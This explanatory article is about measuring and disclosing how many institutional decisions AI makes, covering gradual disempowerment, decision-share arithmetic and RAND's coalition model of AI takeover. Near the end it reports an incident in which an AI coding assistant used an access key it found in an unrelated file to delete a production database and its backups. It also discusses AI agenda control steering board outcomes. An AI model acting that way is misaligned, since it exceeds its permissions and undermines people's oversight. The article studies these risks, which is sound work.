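# Measuring and disclosing how many institutional decisions are made by AI

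## What counts as a decision made by AI, and how a share is calculated

Companies and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to approve applications, screen job candidates and prepare the papers on which officials base their rulings. A *decision share* is the fraction of an institution's decisions of a given kind that it has delegated to AI. Decisions can be counted equally or weighted by the money involved or by their consequences. Several researchers and lawmakers want institutions to calculate and report this share.

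Some researchers worry that the usual indicators would miss a shift of decisions to AI. An agency can hand most of its rulings to software and still pay claims on time, and a company can hand over most of its decisions and still post record profits. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the general worry that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden takeover, while growth hides the loss. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, argues more narrowly that the US government should be able to see how far AI developers have passed their own research decisions to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill that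 Representative George Whitesides introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers developers who want the government to test a model before release. It would require them to disclose, on request, information such as how far AI did the research behind that model "without human review".

### Decisions, delegation and degrees of involvement

Here, a decision is a choice between options for which an institution is answerable, meaning that someone can appeal against it or sue over it. Setting the penalty for a late tax return is a decision, but working out a tax bill from a fixed formula hardly involves a choice. An AI system can also do a lot of work, such as summarising ten thousand files, without making any decisions.

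An institution delegates a decision when an AI system makes it, or when the system's recommendation settles it in practice. The second case is harder to identify, because people can consult a system without deferring to it. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) count it as delegation when someone adopts an AI recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or little thought. They were writing about individuals who ask chatbots about their health or money, but the definition also applies to institutions. So does their suggestion to measure how often users adopt the AI's answer when it contradicts their own earlier view, an expert's advice or an alternative the researcher has given them. They also suggest checking whether people search less, spend less time on the options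 and become less willing to justify the choice in their own words. An agreement rate alone is much less informative, since an official who agrees with the software 95% of the time might have reached most of those answers anyway.

An AI system can be involved in a decision to roughly three degrees. It decides alone when, for example, it issues a permit without any official opening the application. At a slightly lower degree, the system acts, but a person may reverse the result later. A system recommends when it proposes an answer that a person must accept or reject.

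Filtering is harder to classify. Suppose a hiring tool reads 900 applications and passes 40 to a manager, who chooses freely among them. The tool has *agenda control*, the power to choose which options reach the person who decides. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats systems that structure choices like this as decision-makers in effect, even where humans formally make the final decision. That seems right at least for the other 860 applicants, whom the tool rejected by itself.

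Drafting, where AI writes a memo and a person decides from it, is often the most harmless role for AI, but it can still influence the decision because the memo selects facts and frames trade-offs. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, cites older research in which framing and default settings influenced decisions independently of their substance. A drafting system that leaves out the best option has also done some filtering.

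### Formal and real authority

The signature on a decision doesn't reliably show who made it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders have the right to overrule a board, and the board has the right to overrule the executives, but executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

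Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must pick one of several projects. At first the projects look alike, and at least one would be disastrous for each of them, so neither will choose without knowing more. The boss studies the projects and learns what they are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns this with probability *e*. The boss would earn a profit of *B* from her own favourite project but, on average, only *αB* from the subordinate's favourite, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. She keeps the right to overrule him throughout.

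If she has done her homework, she picks her own favourite. If she has not and he has, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because *αB* is better than nothing and any substitute she picked in ignorance might be the disaster. If neither knows anything, no project goes ahead. Her expected payoff, with *g(E)* standing for the cost of her homework, is therefore

$$E B + (1 - E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

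The probability (1 − *E*)*e* in the second term is the chance that the subordinate holds real authority without formal authority. With a busy official and a capable AI system as the subordinate, one might expect values such as *E* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.9. Some project then goes ahead 91% of the time (0.10 plus 0.81). The official signs every project that goes ahead, but the AI system made the choice in 89% of those cases (0.81 out of 0.91).

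In the model, it is rational for the official to check less as the system making the proposals becomes better informed and more trustworthy, because the gain from a little more checking is (1 − *αe*)*B*. That gain falls from 75% of *B* when *α* and *e* are both 0.5 to 19% when both are 0.9. Overload also reduces checking by making it harder, and Aghion and Tirole describe a boss with too many matters to handle who learns less about each and endorses many poor projects as a result.

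They also covered the case where the subordinate acts first and the boss may step in afterwards. Stepping in at that point has drawbacks, and she does it only when they are smaller than the loss from leaving things alone. On this account, a low rate of reversals may mean that the decisions were good or merely that they were hard to undo.

Complete rubber-stamping occurs only if the boss prefers anything she is likely to be offered to nothing at all. If a proposal might harm her and the subordinate can prove what each project is worth, she can refuse to sign until he has ruled out the harmful one, so her formal right has some effect. Much of the paper is also about encouraging initiative in employees who care about careers and perks, and it is doubtful how much of that applies to software. The part about information requires only that the approver know less than the proposer. Pistillo and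 colleagues apply this part to AI agents and conclude that formal human authorisation may not guarantee a human decision. The paper's model cannot show how often people approve what AI proposes, which has to be measured.

### The four choices behind a share

Calculating the share of decisions made by AI requires choosing what counts as a single decision, which total to divide by, how to weight each decision, and how much AI involvement qualifies. None of these choices has a natural default. The example of a hypothetical agency shows how much they affect the result.

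| Decision | Number a month | Value of each | Total value | What AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 8,000 | $100 | $0.8 million | Closes the file alone |
| Claims | 1,900 | $2,000 | $3.8 million | Recommends; officials adopt 95% |
| Rulings | 100 | $50,000 | $5.0 million | Drafts the memo; people decide |
| Total | 10,000 | | $9.6 million | |

The share depends first on how much AI involvement is needed for a decision to count. If only unreviewed decisions count, as the House bill's phrase reads, the agency has delegated its 8,000 renewals, which are 80% of decisions but only 8.3% of the total value ($0.8 million of $9.6 million). If adopted recommendations also count, 95% of the claims are included, adding 1,805 decisions worth $3.61 million, for totals of 9,805 decisions and $4.41 million. If drafting counts, all decisions are included, even the 95 claims on which officials rejected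 the recommendation, because AI contributed to those files too.

| What qualifies as AI involvement | Share by number | Share by value |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed decisions only | 80% | 8.3% |
| Also adopted recommendations | 98% | 46% |
| Also drafting | 100% | 100% |

Every figure in the table correctly describes the same agency in the same month. A minister accused of letting AI run the government would quote 8.3%, and the firm that sold the software would quote 100%.

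The middle row may overstate delegation because it counts every adopted recommendation as a delegated decision, and the signature on a claim doesn't show whether the official thought about it. The true number of delegated claims could be anywhere from 0 to 1,805. Across that range, AI's share of decisions varies only from 80% to 98% by number, but from 8.3% to 46% by value. Counting more files can't narrow the range by value. That requires testing whether officials think about the recommendations they adopt.

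Real data show the same sensitivity. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) sorted the financial conversations in about 1.5 million ChatGPT and Gemini prompts from 6,304 users in the United States and India by whether the user wanted the AI to inform a decision, shape it or act on it. American users asked the AI to act in 0.3% of their financial conversations, to shape a decision (for instance by comparing mortgages) in 58.6%, and to provide information in 63.5%. The figures overlap because a conversation could fall under more than one heading. AI's part in these people's financial decisions could therefore be described as negligible or as extending to most of them, depending on which grade is counted. The unit matters as well, since the American "shape" figure drops to 39.5% when counted by user instead of by conversation.

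The conversations took place from August to October 2025 and came from consumers, not institutions. The researchers classified what people asked for, which doesn't show what they then did. The 0.3% is the least reliable of the figures because real requests to act were so rare that the team trained its classifier for them mostly on invented examples.

An organisation could try to avoid a cut-off by counting each decision as partly made by AI. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats delegation as a weight between 0 and 1. The organisation multiplies the AI's recommendation by the weight and a separately validated recommendation by the remainder, then acts on the sum. This works well for an order quantity or a price, where the weight is a recorded fact about how the organisation decides. It works less well for a permit, which cannot be partly granted. The agency could still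 assign weights by judgement, say 1 for renewals, 0.5 for claims and 0.1 for rulings, and report shares of 90% by number and 33% by value. But choosing 0.5 for claims involves the same judgement as setting a cut-off, and fewer readers will notice it.

The share depends just as much on what counts as one decision. If the software makes three checks on each renewal (identity, eligibility and amount) and the agency logs each check as a decision, the month has 26,000 decisions and the unreviewed share by number rises from 80% to 92%, even though the office works as before. Counts of AI activity are very easy to inflate in this way. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, which took around 10,000 coordinated agents 88 hours. One person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years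 to read the text the agents generated. If activity is measured this way, AI's share of it will move towards 100% regardless of what people still decide.

The agency might argue that renewals follow a formula, so they are not decisions and don't belong in the denominator. Excluding them leaves 2,000 decisions worth $8.8 million, and the unreviewed share falls to zero. If adopted recommendations are included, the share is 90% by number and 41% by value. The agency might also question which decisions are "of the same kind". Pooling all three kinds gives the figures in the table. Calculating them separately gives 100% for renewals, 95% for claims if adopted recommendations count, and zero for rulings unless drafting counts. The separate figures are more useful because the pooled 46% hides the fact that one whole line of business runs without people. Pistillo and colleagues raise the same objection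 to company-wide averages, which can conceal a line of research that AI leads from end to end.

Money is the easiest weight to apply, but it is often a poor one. A $100 renewal might be for the licence a taxi driver needs to work. If the agency judged that a wrong refusal does $1,000 worth of harm, and used that figure in place of the fee, renewals would account for $8 million of the $16.8 million total, and the unreviewed share by value would rise from 8.3% to 48%. Few institutions will volunteer to make this calculation, and two that did would probably estimate the harm differently.

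The cases below are the measures proposed in research on gradual disempowerment, a formal model from the research institute RAND, the figures AI companies publish about themselves, proposals to make those companies report more, government registers, laws on automated decisions, and financial reporting. They differ on these four choices, so percentages from different cases cannot be compared without checking what was counted in each.

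## The measurements proposed in the gradual disempowerment paper

Kulveit and colleagues base their case for measurements on why they think institutions serve people's interests. Votes, laws and consumer choice are part of the reason, and the rest is that institutions need people. A government that relies on income tax needs citizens with jobs, and it needs officials and soldiers who will carry out orders. A company needs staff who turn up and customers who can pay. People can withhold their labour, obedience and money, so institutions have a reason to keep them reasonably content even where no law requires it.

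AI that can do the same work weakens that reason. The plain-language summary of *Position*, the version of the paper that appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2025, describes states that are funded mainly by taxes on AI profits and so have little incentive to ensure that their citizens are represented. This can happen without anyone intending it. Managers replace people with software because it is more competitive, and the paper predicts that managers who refuse will eventually lose out to those who don't. Economic growth can hide this change, so a government has to measure human influence separately. The paper suggests indicators for the economy, culture and politics.

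### The economic indicators

One suggestion is to track AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP) as a category separate from labour and capital. National accounts have no such category. They divide income from production mainly into wages and returns to capital (profits, rent and interest), so what an AI system earns for its owner counts as capital income.

To separate out AI's contribution to GDP, a statistician would have to decide what the AI earned. Suppose an insurer has revenue of $50 million, pays $30 million in wages and $10 million to suppliers, and keeps $10 million as profit. Its contribution to GDP is wages plus profit, or $40 million. It then replaces claims staff who earn $10 million in total with an AI service that costs $2 million. If the AI provider has no suppliers of its own, the two firms together still contribute $40 million. AI's share of that is 5% if it is measured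 by the price of the service, and 25% if it is measured by the wages the service replaced. If competition later halves the price, the 5% drops to 2.5%, even though the software handles as many claims as before. A share based on prices could therefore fall while AI takes over more of the work.

Official figures do not yet provide either version. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses public and institutional statistics on AI investment, firms' adoption of AI, robots, energy demand and the labour market, and does not estimate AI's effect on GDP. Urwin (2026) says in *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job* that the US government is struggling to compile data even on jobs.

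The paper also proposes tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. To calculate it, a company would need a list of its major decisions and, for each one, a record of who proposed the options and what people changed. Board minutes mostly record approvals, which show only who had formal authority.

"Major" could mean expensive, hard to reverse or serious for outsiders. Closing a small rural clinic might meet the last two definitions but cost very little. Some decisions also matter only in bulk. A retailer's software may set 50,000 prices a day, none of them major, although together they determine the firm's revenue. The retailer could report that AI makes none of its major decisions, either by counting each price separately or by treating its pricing policy as a single decision that people made when they bought the software.

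The word "primarily" is no clearer. It could mean that AI did most of the analysis, that it proposed the option the company chose, or that people would have chosen differently without it. The last meaning is the closest to influence, but testing it requires a second team to decide the same cases without AI. That is feasible for loan applications but hardly for a merger. Another definition, from a RAND model, is based on whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. As of 2026, nobody appears to collect the fraction under any definition. The forum post *I started with a workplace question*, which is about gradual disempowerment, treats indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions as something researchers would still have to develop.

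Measuring unsupervised AI spending would require banks and payment firms to mark each payment that software started and no person approved. Payments already leave records, but no public statistic appears to make this distinction. Banks and payment firms would also need a rule for purchases that software makes within a budget a person approved. If a marketing manager approves $10,000 a day for online advertising and software bids for each slot, the manager has supervised the budget but none of the purchases. Trading makes the total even less meaningful, because a program that buys and resells the same $1 million of shares 100 times in a day could be counted as spending $100 million without ever having more than $1 million at stake.

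The nearest published figure covers traffic through Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build the company's Claude models into their own software. Anthropic (2026) found that automated trading and market operations at least doubled their share of this traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. However, the category includes software that only informs traders or proposes investments, and the share is of requests, so it doesn't measure how much money moved.

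### Indicators for culture and politics

The cultural indicators include the share of widely consumed content that AI mainly created, and the prevalence and closeness of people's relationships with AI systems. Streaming and social media companies know what people watch, but they can't always tell how it was made. "Mainly" is also unclear in the same way as "primarily" when, for example, a person writes a song and AI performs it. These indicators relate to institutions only indirectly, through the public opinion that institutions respond to.

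For politics, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. These data are the easiest on the list to get, because anyone can count the words, exceptions and cross-references in published laws. But tax codes were hard to read long before AI. AI could also help citizens understand a long law, or help a ministry draft a short one that leaves the details to software.

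Another political indicator is the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and security. Measuring it would require a record of what AI did in each ruling, policy paper or operation. Some governments list the AI systems they use, but these lists don't show how many decisions each system makes. Security services also have good reasons to publish less than other agencies. It is also unclear whose view of what counts as "major" should apply, since a bail decision is routine for the court but very serious for the defendant.

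The paper's remaining political suggestion is to check whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. Political scientists can compare what voters say they want in surveys with what governments later do. This takes years of data, and if policy began to match voters' preferences less closely, it would be hard to tell whether AI or something else, such as lobbying, was responsible. It is still arguably the best measurement on the list, because it tracks human influence directly, whereas most of the others track AI activity and leave readers to infer its effect on human influence.

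### Tipping points and stopgaps

"Gradual Disempowerment" lists as an open question how to distinguish AI that usefully augments people from AI that displaces their influence. Another is where the tipping points lie beyond which human influence is too weak to recover.

A decision share alone probably can't locate a tipping point. The agency in the earlier example, which lets software close 80% of its files, can take the work back as long as it employs people who know how to do it. Ten years after those people have left, the share is still 80%, but taking the work back may be close to impossible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns against treating indicators of AI progress as trip wires that automatically set off a response, and instead recommends using them to organise continued assessment and give people a shared vocabulary. The warning was about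 AI capabilities, but it seems to apply at least as well to institutions, because researchers have very few past cases from which to estimate a threshold.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also argues that limits on AI influence, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions or taxes on AI revenue, would mostly be stopgaps. Keeping people in charge becomes a greater disadvantage as AI improves, so companies and countries that obey the limits fall further behind those that don't. On this view, publishing the share of decisions made by AI could show a government that its limits were failing and give it some time to respond, but it wouldn't remove the competitive pressure.

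### Adoption and disempowerment

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that many proposed metrics don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they aren't necessarily disempowered in an important sense, and many people will be pleased that AI does so much valuable work for them. The objection applies to most of the metrics listed in the gradual disempowerment paper. For example, two tax offices that use the same software for 90% of their letters would have identical adoption figures, even if officials in one office set the rules and officials in the other couldn't say what the rules are.

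The post suggests several measures that might separate such cases. One is predictability, on the view that people are more disempowered if they are less able to predict important features of a system's behaviour. Its example is an artist, who is empowered when she can realise a particular vision, whereas prompting an image generator is more like choosing among whatever comes out. A tax office could test this by giving officials 100 new files and asking them to predict the software's recommendations. The score would need a baseline, because if the software recommends approving 90% of files, an official who always guesses "approve" will be right 90% of the time. Even a high score wouldn't show that officials control the system, since a prisoner may know exactly when the guards will lock the door and still be unable to stop them.

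The post also mentions formal measures of power from research on artificial agents. In simplified form, the power a person has in situation *s* is the best result she could get, averaged over the goals *g* she might have:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[V^{*}_{g}(s)\right]$$

Suppose a minister can choose any of four budgets, and she has one of four equally likely goals, each of which exactly one budget fulfils. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, her power is 1. If an AI system shortlists two budgets without knowing her goal, her power falls to 0.5. This measure can therefore quantify agenda control, which adoption figures leave out.

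The formula's weakness is that it measures what she "could get", which assumes that she picks the best budget available. If all four budgets arrive in a form she can't understand and she picks blindly, she will succeed a quarter of the time, yet her formal power is still 1. The post illustrates this with a remote control for the universe whose buttons have no labels. A commenter adds that a programming language lets a musician make every possible sound but doesn't empower them the way a piano does. A usable measure for institutions would have to include what the people in charge understand, which again requires testing them.

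The easiest option in the post is to ask people whether they feel disempowered, but there is evidence that their answers depend on when they are asked. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) rates conversations with Claude by their potential to disempower the user. On its scale for actions, a case is "mild" if the user asks for input but keeps authority over the decision, and "severe" if the user outsources many decisions across different areas of life. The scale is an attempt to separate kinds of use, but it covers only individuals. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that users tended to rate potentially disempowering exchanges favourably at the time, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on them. It also reports that such exchanges were becoming more common.

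A survey of about 9,700 Claude users suggests the same. Anthropic (2026) found that those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work, and reported learning as much as everyone else. The company notes that skills can erode even while people report learning more. The respondents were far from typical (about 30% worked in computing or mathematics and only 12% were women), but enthusiasm among heavy users would be a problem for self-reports in any institution. The post's other suggestions are to send approvers cases they ought to flag and to combine adoption figures with interviews.

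### Attempts to fill in the list

The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to gather indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems, together with recent news. It depends on others to produce the numbers, and nobody seems to have done so for major corporate decisions or unsupervised spending. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, by one of the paper's authors, collects examples instead, such as Albania's AI minister. It also argues that economic interest in AI is already turning into political influence, and that people acting for their own local reasons will generally start this process. Measuring the share of decisions made by AI would miss this influence, because an executive's decision to fund a campaign against AI regulation would count as a human one.

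The most regular data come from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Software sorts a sample of conversations into five patterns and groups these as automated or augmented. A conversation is automated if the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document") or only sends back corrections. It is augmented if the user works on the task with Claude, asks it to check something or tries to learn. On the chat site Claude.ai, according to Anthropic (2026), 41% of conversations were automated in January 2025, about 49% in August and 45% in November. The augmented share in those months was 56%, about 47% and 52%, and the trade publication PPC Land gives 53% for February 2026.

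Businesses using the API delegate more to Claude than Claude.ai users do. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses through the API followed automated patterns, compared with about 50% of uses on Claude.ai. By February 2026, the automated share of API traffic had fallen sharply, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. If that is right, the drop is weak evidence that businesses took any work back.

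The June 2026 report compares products on a five-point scale of how much Claude decides by itself. Sessions in Claude Code, a tool for longer tasks, scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in the chat and office products. Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of the gap to people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products but a single human prompt in Claude Code. This may be the most useful finding in the series for institutions, because it suggests that an office that discusses every draft could stop doing so after changing tools, without anyone deciding to delegate more.

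None of these percentages measures the share of decisions made by AI. A request to translate a document counts as automated although it involves hardly any choice, while a long discussion in which a manager asks Claude whether to close a branch, and then does what it recommends, counts as augmented. The percentages are shares of Claude use, so the 77% would be the same whether those businesses used Claude for a tenth of their work or nearly all of it. Anthropic explains that Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks, so the unit being counted is also inconsistent. The records end when Claude answers, before anyone at the company has checked the result or acted on it.

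Interviews can cover that later stage. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, and the interviews were more about work than about who makes decisions. But reorganisation matters for tipping points, because a company that has rebuilt its jobs around AI will find it harder to take decisions back than one that has only bought subscriptions. An interviewer could ask both kinds of company which decisions their staff could still make if the software were switched off.

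## RAND's model of who can settle an outcome

Kulveit and colleagues would count the major decisions that AI "primarily" makes, but that word is hard to define. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) instead ask whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. They worry that, past some threshold, people may no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to take decisions back. No widely accepted metrics track the approach to such a threshold, so they propose three.

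These metrics measure who could settle a decision, whereas a decision share covers only decisions already made. If a company gives an AI system a seat on its board and the system's vote has not yet changed a result, the company might report a share of zero even though the system could cast the deciding vote next month.

### Decisive and minimal coalitions

The model draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision. In that field, a coalition is any set of members. It is decisive for option *x* over option *y* if the group must prefer *x* whenever everyone in the coalition does, whatever the other members want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. On a five-member board that votes by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four are decisive but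 not minimal, because if one left, the remaining three would still be decisive.

A decisive coalition can have just one member. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which applies the concept to combining the beliefs of several agents, calls that member a dictator.

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow used decisive coalitions to prove the best-known theorem in the field. He required a rule to rank three or more options consistently whatever the members prefer, follow the members when they all agree, and compare any two options using only members' preferences between those two. The agreement condition makes the whole group decisive. Arrow's conditions also imply that a coalition decisive for one pair of options is decisive for every pair, and that any decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller one. Repeatedly shrinking the coalition leaves one decisive person, so only a dictatorship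 meets all the conditions.

Majority voting avoids dictatorship but doesn't guarantee consistent group preferences. Suppose two board members rank three options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. The board then prefers A to B by three votes to two, B to C by four to one, and C to A by three to two. Whoever chooses the two options for the final vote therefore determines which one wins.

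### The metrics on a five-member board

Moon and Boudreaux's three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of minimal coalitions and their composition. A five-member board under majority rule has 16 decisive coalitions: ten of three members, five of four, and the full board. The three-member coalitions are the minimal ones. If the company replaces its directors with AI systems one at a time, the minimal coalitions still have three members, but their composition changes.

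| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each replacement of a person with an AI member shifts 20% of the seats, but the effect on coalitions varies a lot. The first AI member removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. With two AI members, the three people can still pass anything they all agree on, but if they split, the AI members decide the outcome by voting together. The third AI member matters most, because people can then no longer pass or block anything without AI support, while the AI members can do both without human support. Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics can detect nonlinear acceleration, and the all-AI column is a small example, rising by one, then three, then six.

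RAND calls replacing directors in this way *AI enfranchisement*, in which AI systems gain decision-making power and change the make-up of decisive groups. It distinguishes this from *human disenfranchisement*, in which fewer people take part. Suppose the company gives no seats to AI but cuts the board from five people to three because software now does most of the preparation. The minimal coalitions are still all human, but their size drops from three to two. If the company later leaves a single director in charge, it drops to one.

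Size can mislead too, so the size of the minimal coalitions and the share that are all human need to be read together. If the company keeps its five human directors and adds two AI members, the minimal coalition grows from three members to four, which would normally suggest that power is more widely shared. But only five of the 35 minimal coalitions (14%) are now all human, although people hold 71% of the seats.

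The distribution of decisive coalitions matters most in an institution that settles different questions in different ways. At the hypothetical agency whose software closes 8,000 renewals a month by itself, the software is a decisive coalition of one for renewals. For the 100 rulings, the decisive coalitions contain only people, at least if one ignores who drafted the memo. A list of the coalitions for each kind of decision would show where the agency has handed over power, but not how many files are involved. A decision share gives a sense of that volume, so it would make sense to publish both.

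### An AI that chooses the options

Moon and Boudreaux's remaining pathway is agenda control. Suppose all five directors are human, and an AI system reads ten proposals and selects two for a vote. Counting votes gives ten minimal coalitions, all human, the same as on a board that uses no AI. But the board cannot choose any of the other eight proposals.

How much this matters depends on how the software chooses the shortlist. Suppose the directors would all rank the ten proposals in the same order. A shortlist of two drawn at random would include their favourite only one time in five. If the software selects in favour of a particular proposal and has the directors' ranking, it can get any proposal adopted except the one they like least. For example, it can get their ninth choice adopted by pairing it with their tenth. When the directors disagree, it can get any proposal adopted that would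 beat at least one of the others. If their preferences run in a circle, as in the earlier example, that includes every option in the circle.

Boudreaux considers this the subtlest of the pathways. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, he points out that people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded. A director who reads two proposals in full and argues hard over them may feel entirely in charge, unaware that the AI had excluded others.

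The coalition metrics can cover this case if one applies them to the whole process instead of only the vote. To adopt a given proposal, the software must select it and three board members must then vote for it. This makes ten minimal coalitions of four, and the software belongs to all of them. An AI system with one ordinary seat on the board belongs to only six of the board's ten minimal coalitions, so by this count choosing the shortlist is a stronger position than having a vote.

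That result assumes that the directors have to accept the shortlist. If any three of them can demand the full list, the count no longer includes the software and again includes ten all-human coalitions. This fully restores the directors' formal authority, but a shortlist of two plausible proposals gives them no reason to use it. The coalition count is then a poor guide to real authority. A board could check who has real authority by having someone outside the process read a sample of the rejected proposals.

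Goal-based measures of power, like the one used for the minister's four budgets, would show the loss directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes one that also accounts for people's limited rationality, their beliefs and social norms. If the directors would never think to ask for the full list, their measured power would be lower, whatever rights they have. But calculating such a measure requires a list of possible goals and a model of how the directors think, whereas counting coalitions on a board requires only the rulebook.

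### The end state

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that institutions use this state as a reference point to monitor how far they are from irreversibility.

In the interview, Boudreaux says people might not recover from it because the AI systems would be in control and would have to agree to hand power back. People might also have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from many decision-making structures at once would be costly and complicated.

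Only the first of these follows from the definition, and only if "all choices" includes the choice of who decides. A board with three AI members is far from the end state if shareholders can replace them at the next annual meeting. It would be much closer if those members' votes could also change the shareholders' rights. Anyone using the metrics would have to examine the power to appoint and remove decision-makers and to rewrite the rules, as well as everyday decisions.

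The number of minimal coalitions is also a poor warning sign by itself. A jury that must be unanimous has exactly one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and that coalition is decisive for every verdict. On the standard definitions, the jury fits the description of the end state as far as verdicts go, even though each juror can block a verdict and nobody has lost any influence. The end state is worrying because of who is in the coalition and how few they are, so the test has to include the coalition's size and composition.

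Coalition metrics would not register a loss of skills, because a director who can no longer read a balance sheet still has a vote. That loss needs a different kind of model. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how human capability and delegation to AI affect each other over time. It assumes that people need both existing capability and practice to learn, and that they forget what they don't use. Park, Kim and Han calibrate the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and find a critical threshold for the loss of capability.

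### Applying the model to real institutions

Moon and Boudreaux consider their formal metrics applicable to many kinds of decision-making processes, but RAND's summary of the report does not describe applying them to a real institution. In June 2026, Boudreaux said that RAND was still developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. So there are no published values of the metrics yet for an actual agency or company.

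Getting those values would be easy for a legislature or a board, because the voting rules are written down. But most institutions don't decide things by voting. When a hospital discharges a patient, the doctor, the bed manager and the insurer may all have some say, and no document states whose agreement is enough. The hospital's records show who agreed in each case, but not which smaller group would have been enough. A department of 20 people contains more than a million possible coalitions, and only a tiny fraction of them will ever form. A researcher would have to rely on interviews and on the rare cases where someone objected and was overruled.

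Computer systems are a partial exception, since access permissions work rather like voting rules. The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary on the RAND report, opens with an incident at PocketOS in April 2026. An AI software assistant ran into a login error, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and all the backups in nine seconds. No one was asked to approve any step. The company later recovered the database. In the model's terms, any person or program with that key was a decisive coalition of one for deleting the data. PocketOS could have discovered this beforehand by checking what each key allowed, which is much easier than working out who really decides in a hospital.

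Advice is harder to fit into this model, because an adviser has no vote and may not control the options either. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) found that experts analysing data with an AI agent went along with its randomly assigned preference on 86% of analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Because each expert was free to choose otherwise, a coalition count would record the expert as the sole decision-maker and the agent as having no power. One could add the agent to the coalition whenever the expert defers, but identifying those cases takes an experiment like this one, which would already show how much influence the agent has.

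Another difficulty is telling whether several AI members are really separate. Two AI members that run on the same model and receive the same papers may vote the same way nearly every time. If they always do, and the other three members of a five-member board are humans who vote as if tossing coins, the AI pair gets its way unless all three humans oppose it, which is 87.5% of the time. A single independent member would be on the winning side 69% of the time if the other four tossed coins. Three identical AI members form one of ten minimal coalitions if they are counted separately, but the only one if they are counted as a single decision-maker with three votes. In that case, the board has reached the end state for its own decisions.

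It also matters who controls the AI members. The provider can change the model, and whoever writes the instructions can tell the AI members what to favour. If the chair of the board writes the instructions for three AI members, the chair in effect gains a majority, and the other people on the board lose influence to the chair rather than to AI. The count in the table would be the same whether they lost influence to the chair or to AI. To distinguish the two, a company would have to report who can alter each system and whether the systems share a provider, which is closer to an ownership record than to a voting record.

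### Minimum human participation and the ability to go back

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes fields such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on what legitimacy and reversibility require in each field. Such requirements would go further than the disclosure thresholds in company law, which only trigger a report. Moon and Boudreaux add that organisations such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could make coalition composition a measurable dimension of AI risk.

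"Human presence" could mean at least two things. One rule would require a person in every minimal coalition, so that AI systems can never act alone. Another would require at least one minimal coalition made up entirely of people, so that people can always act without AI. On a five-member board with majority voting, both rules allow up to two AI members. If decisions need four votes, the first rule allows up to three AI members, because any four members would include a person, but the second allows only one. The first rule seems more important for the military use of force, where the main fear is action without human consent. The second seems more important for a power grid that has to keep running when its software fails.

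Both rules are easy to satisfy on paper. If one counts only votes, an all-human board that votes on an AI shortlist passes them, and so does an office where a person signs whatever the software proposes. Moon and Boudreaux partly address this by calling for new "agency evaluations". They want researchers to design benchmarks for when AI systems reduce the number of people in decisive coalitions, influence outcomes or shape which alternatives reach the people deciding. A benchmark for influence would have to measure behaviour, since influence isn't visible from the rules alone.

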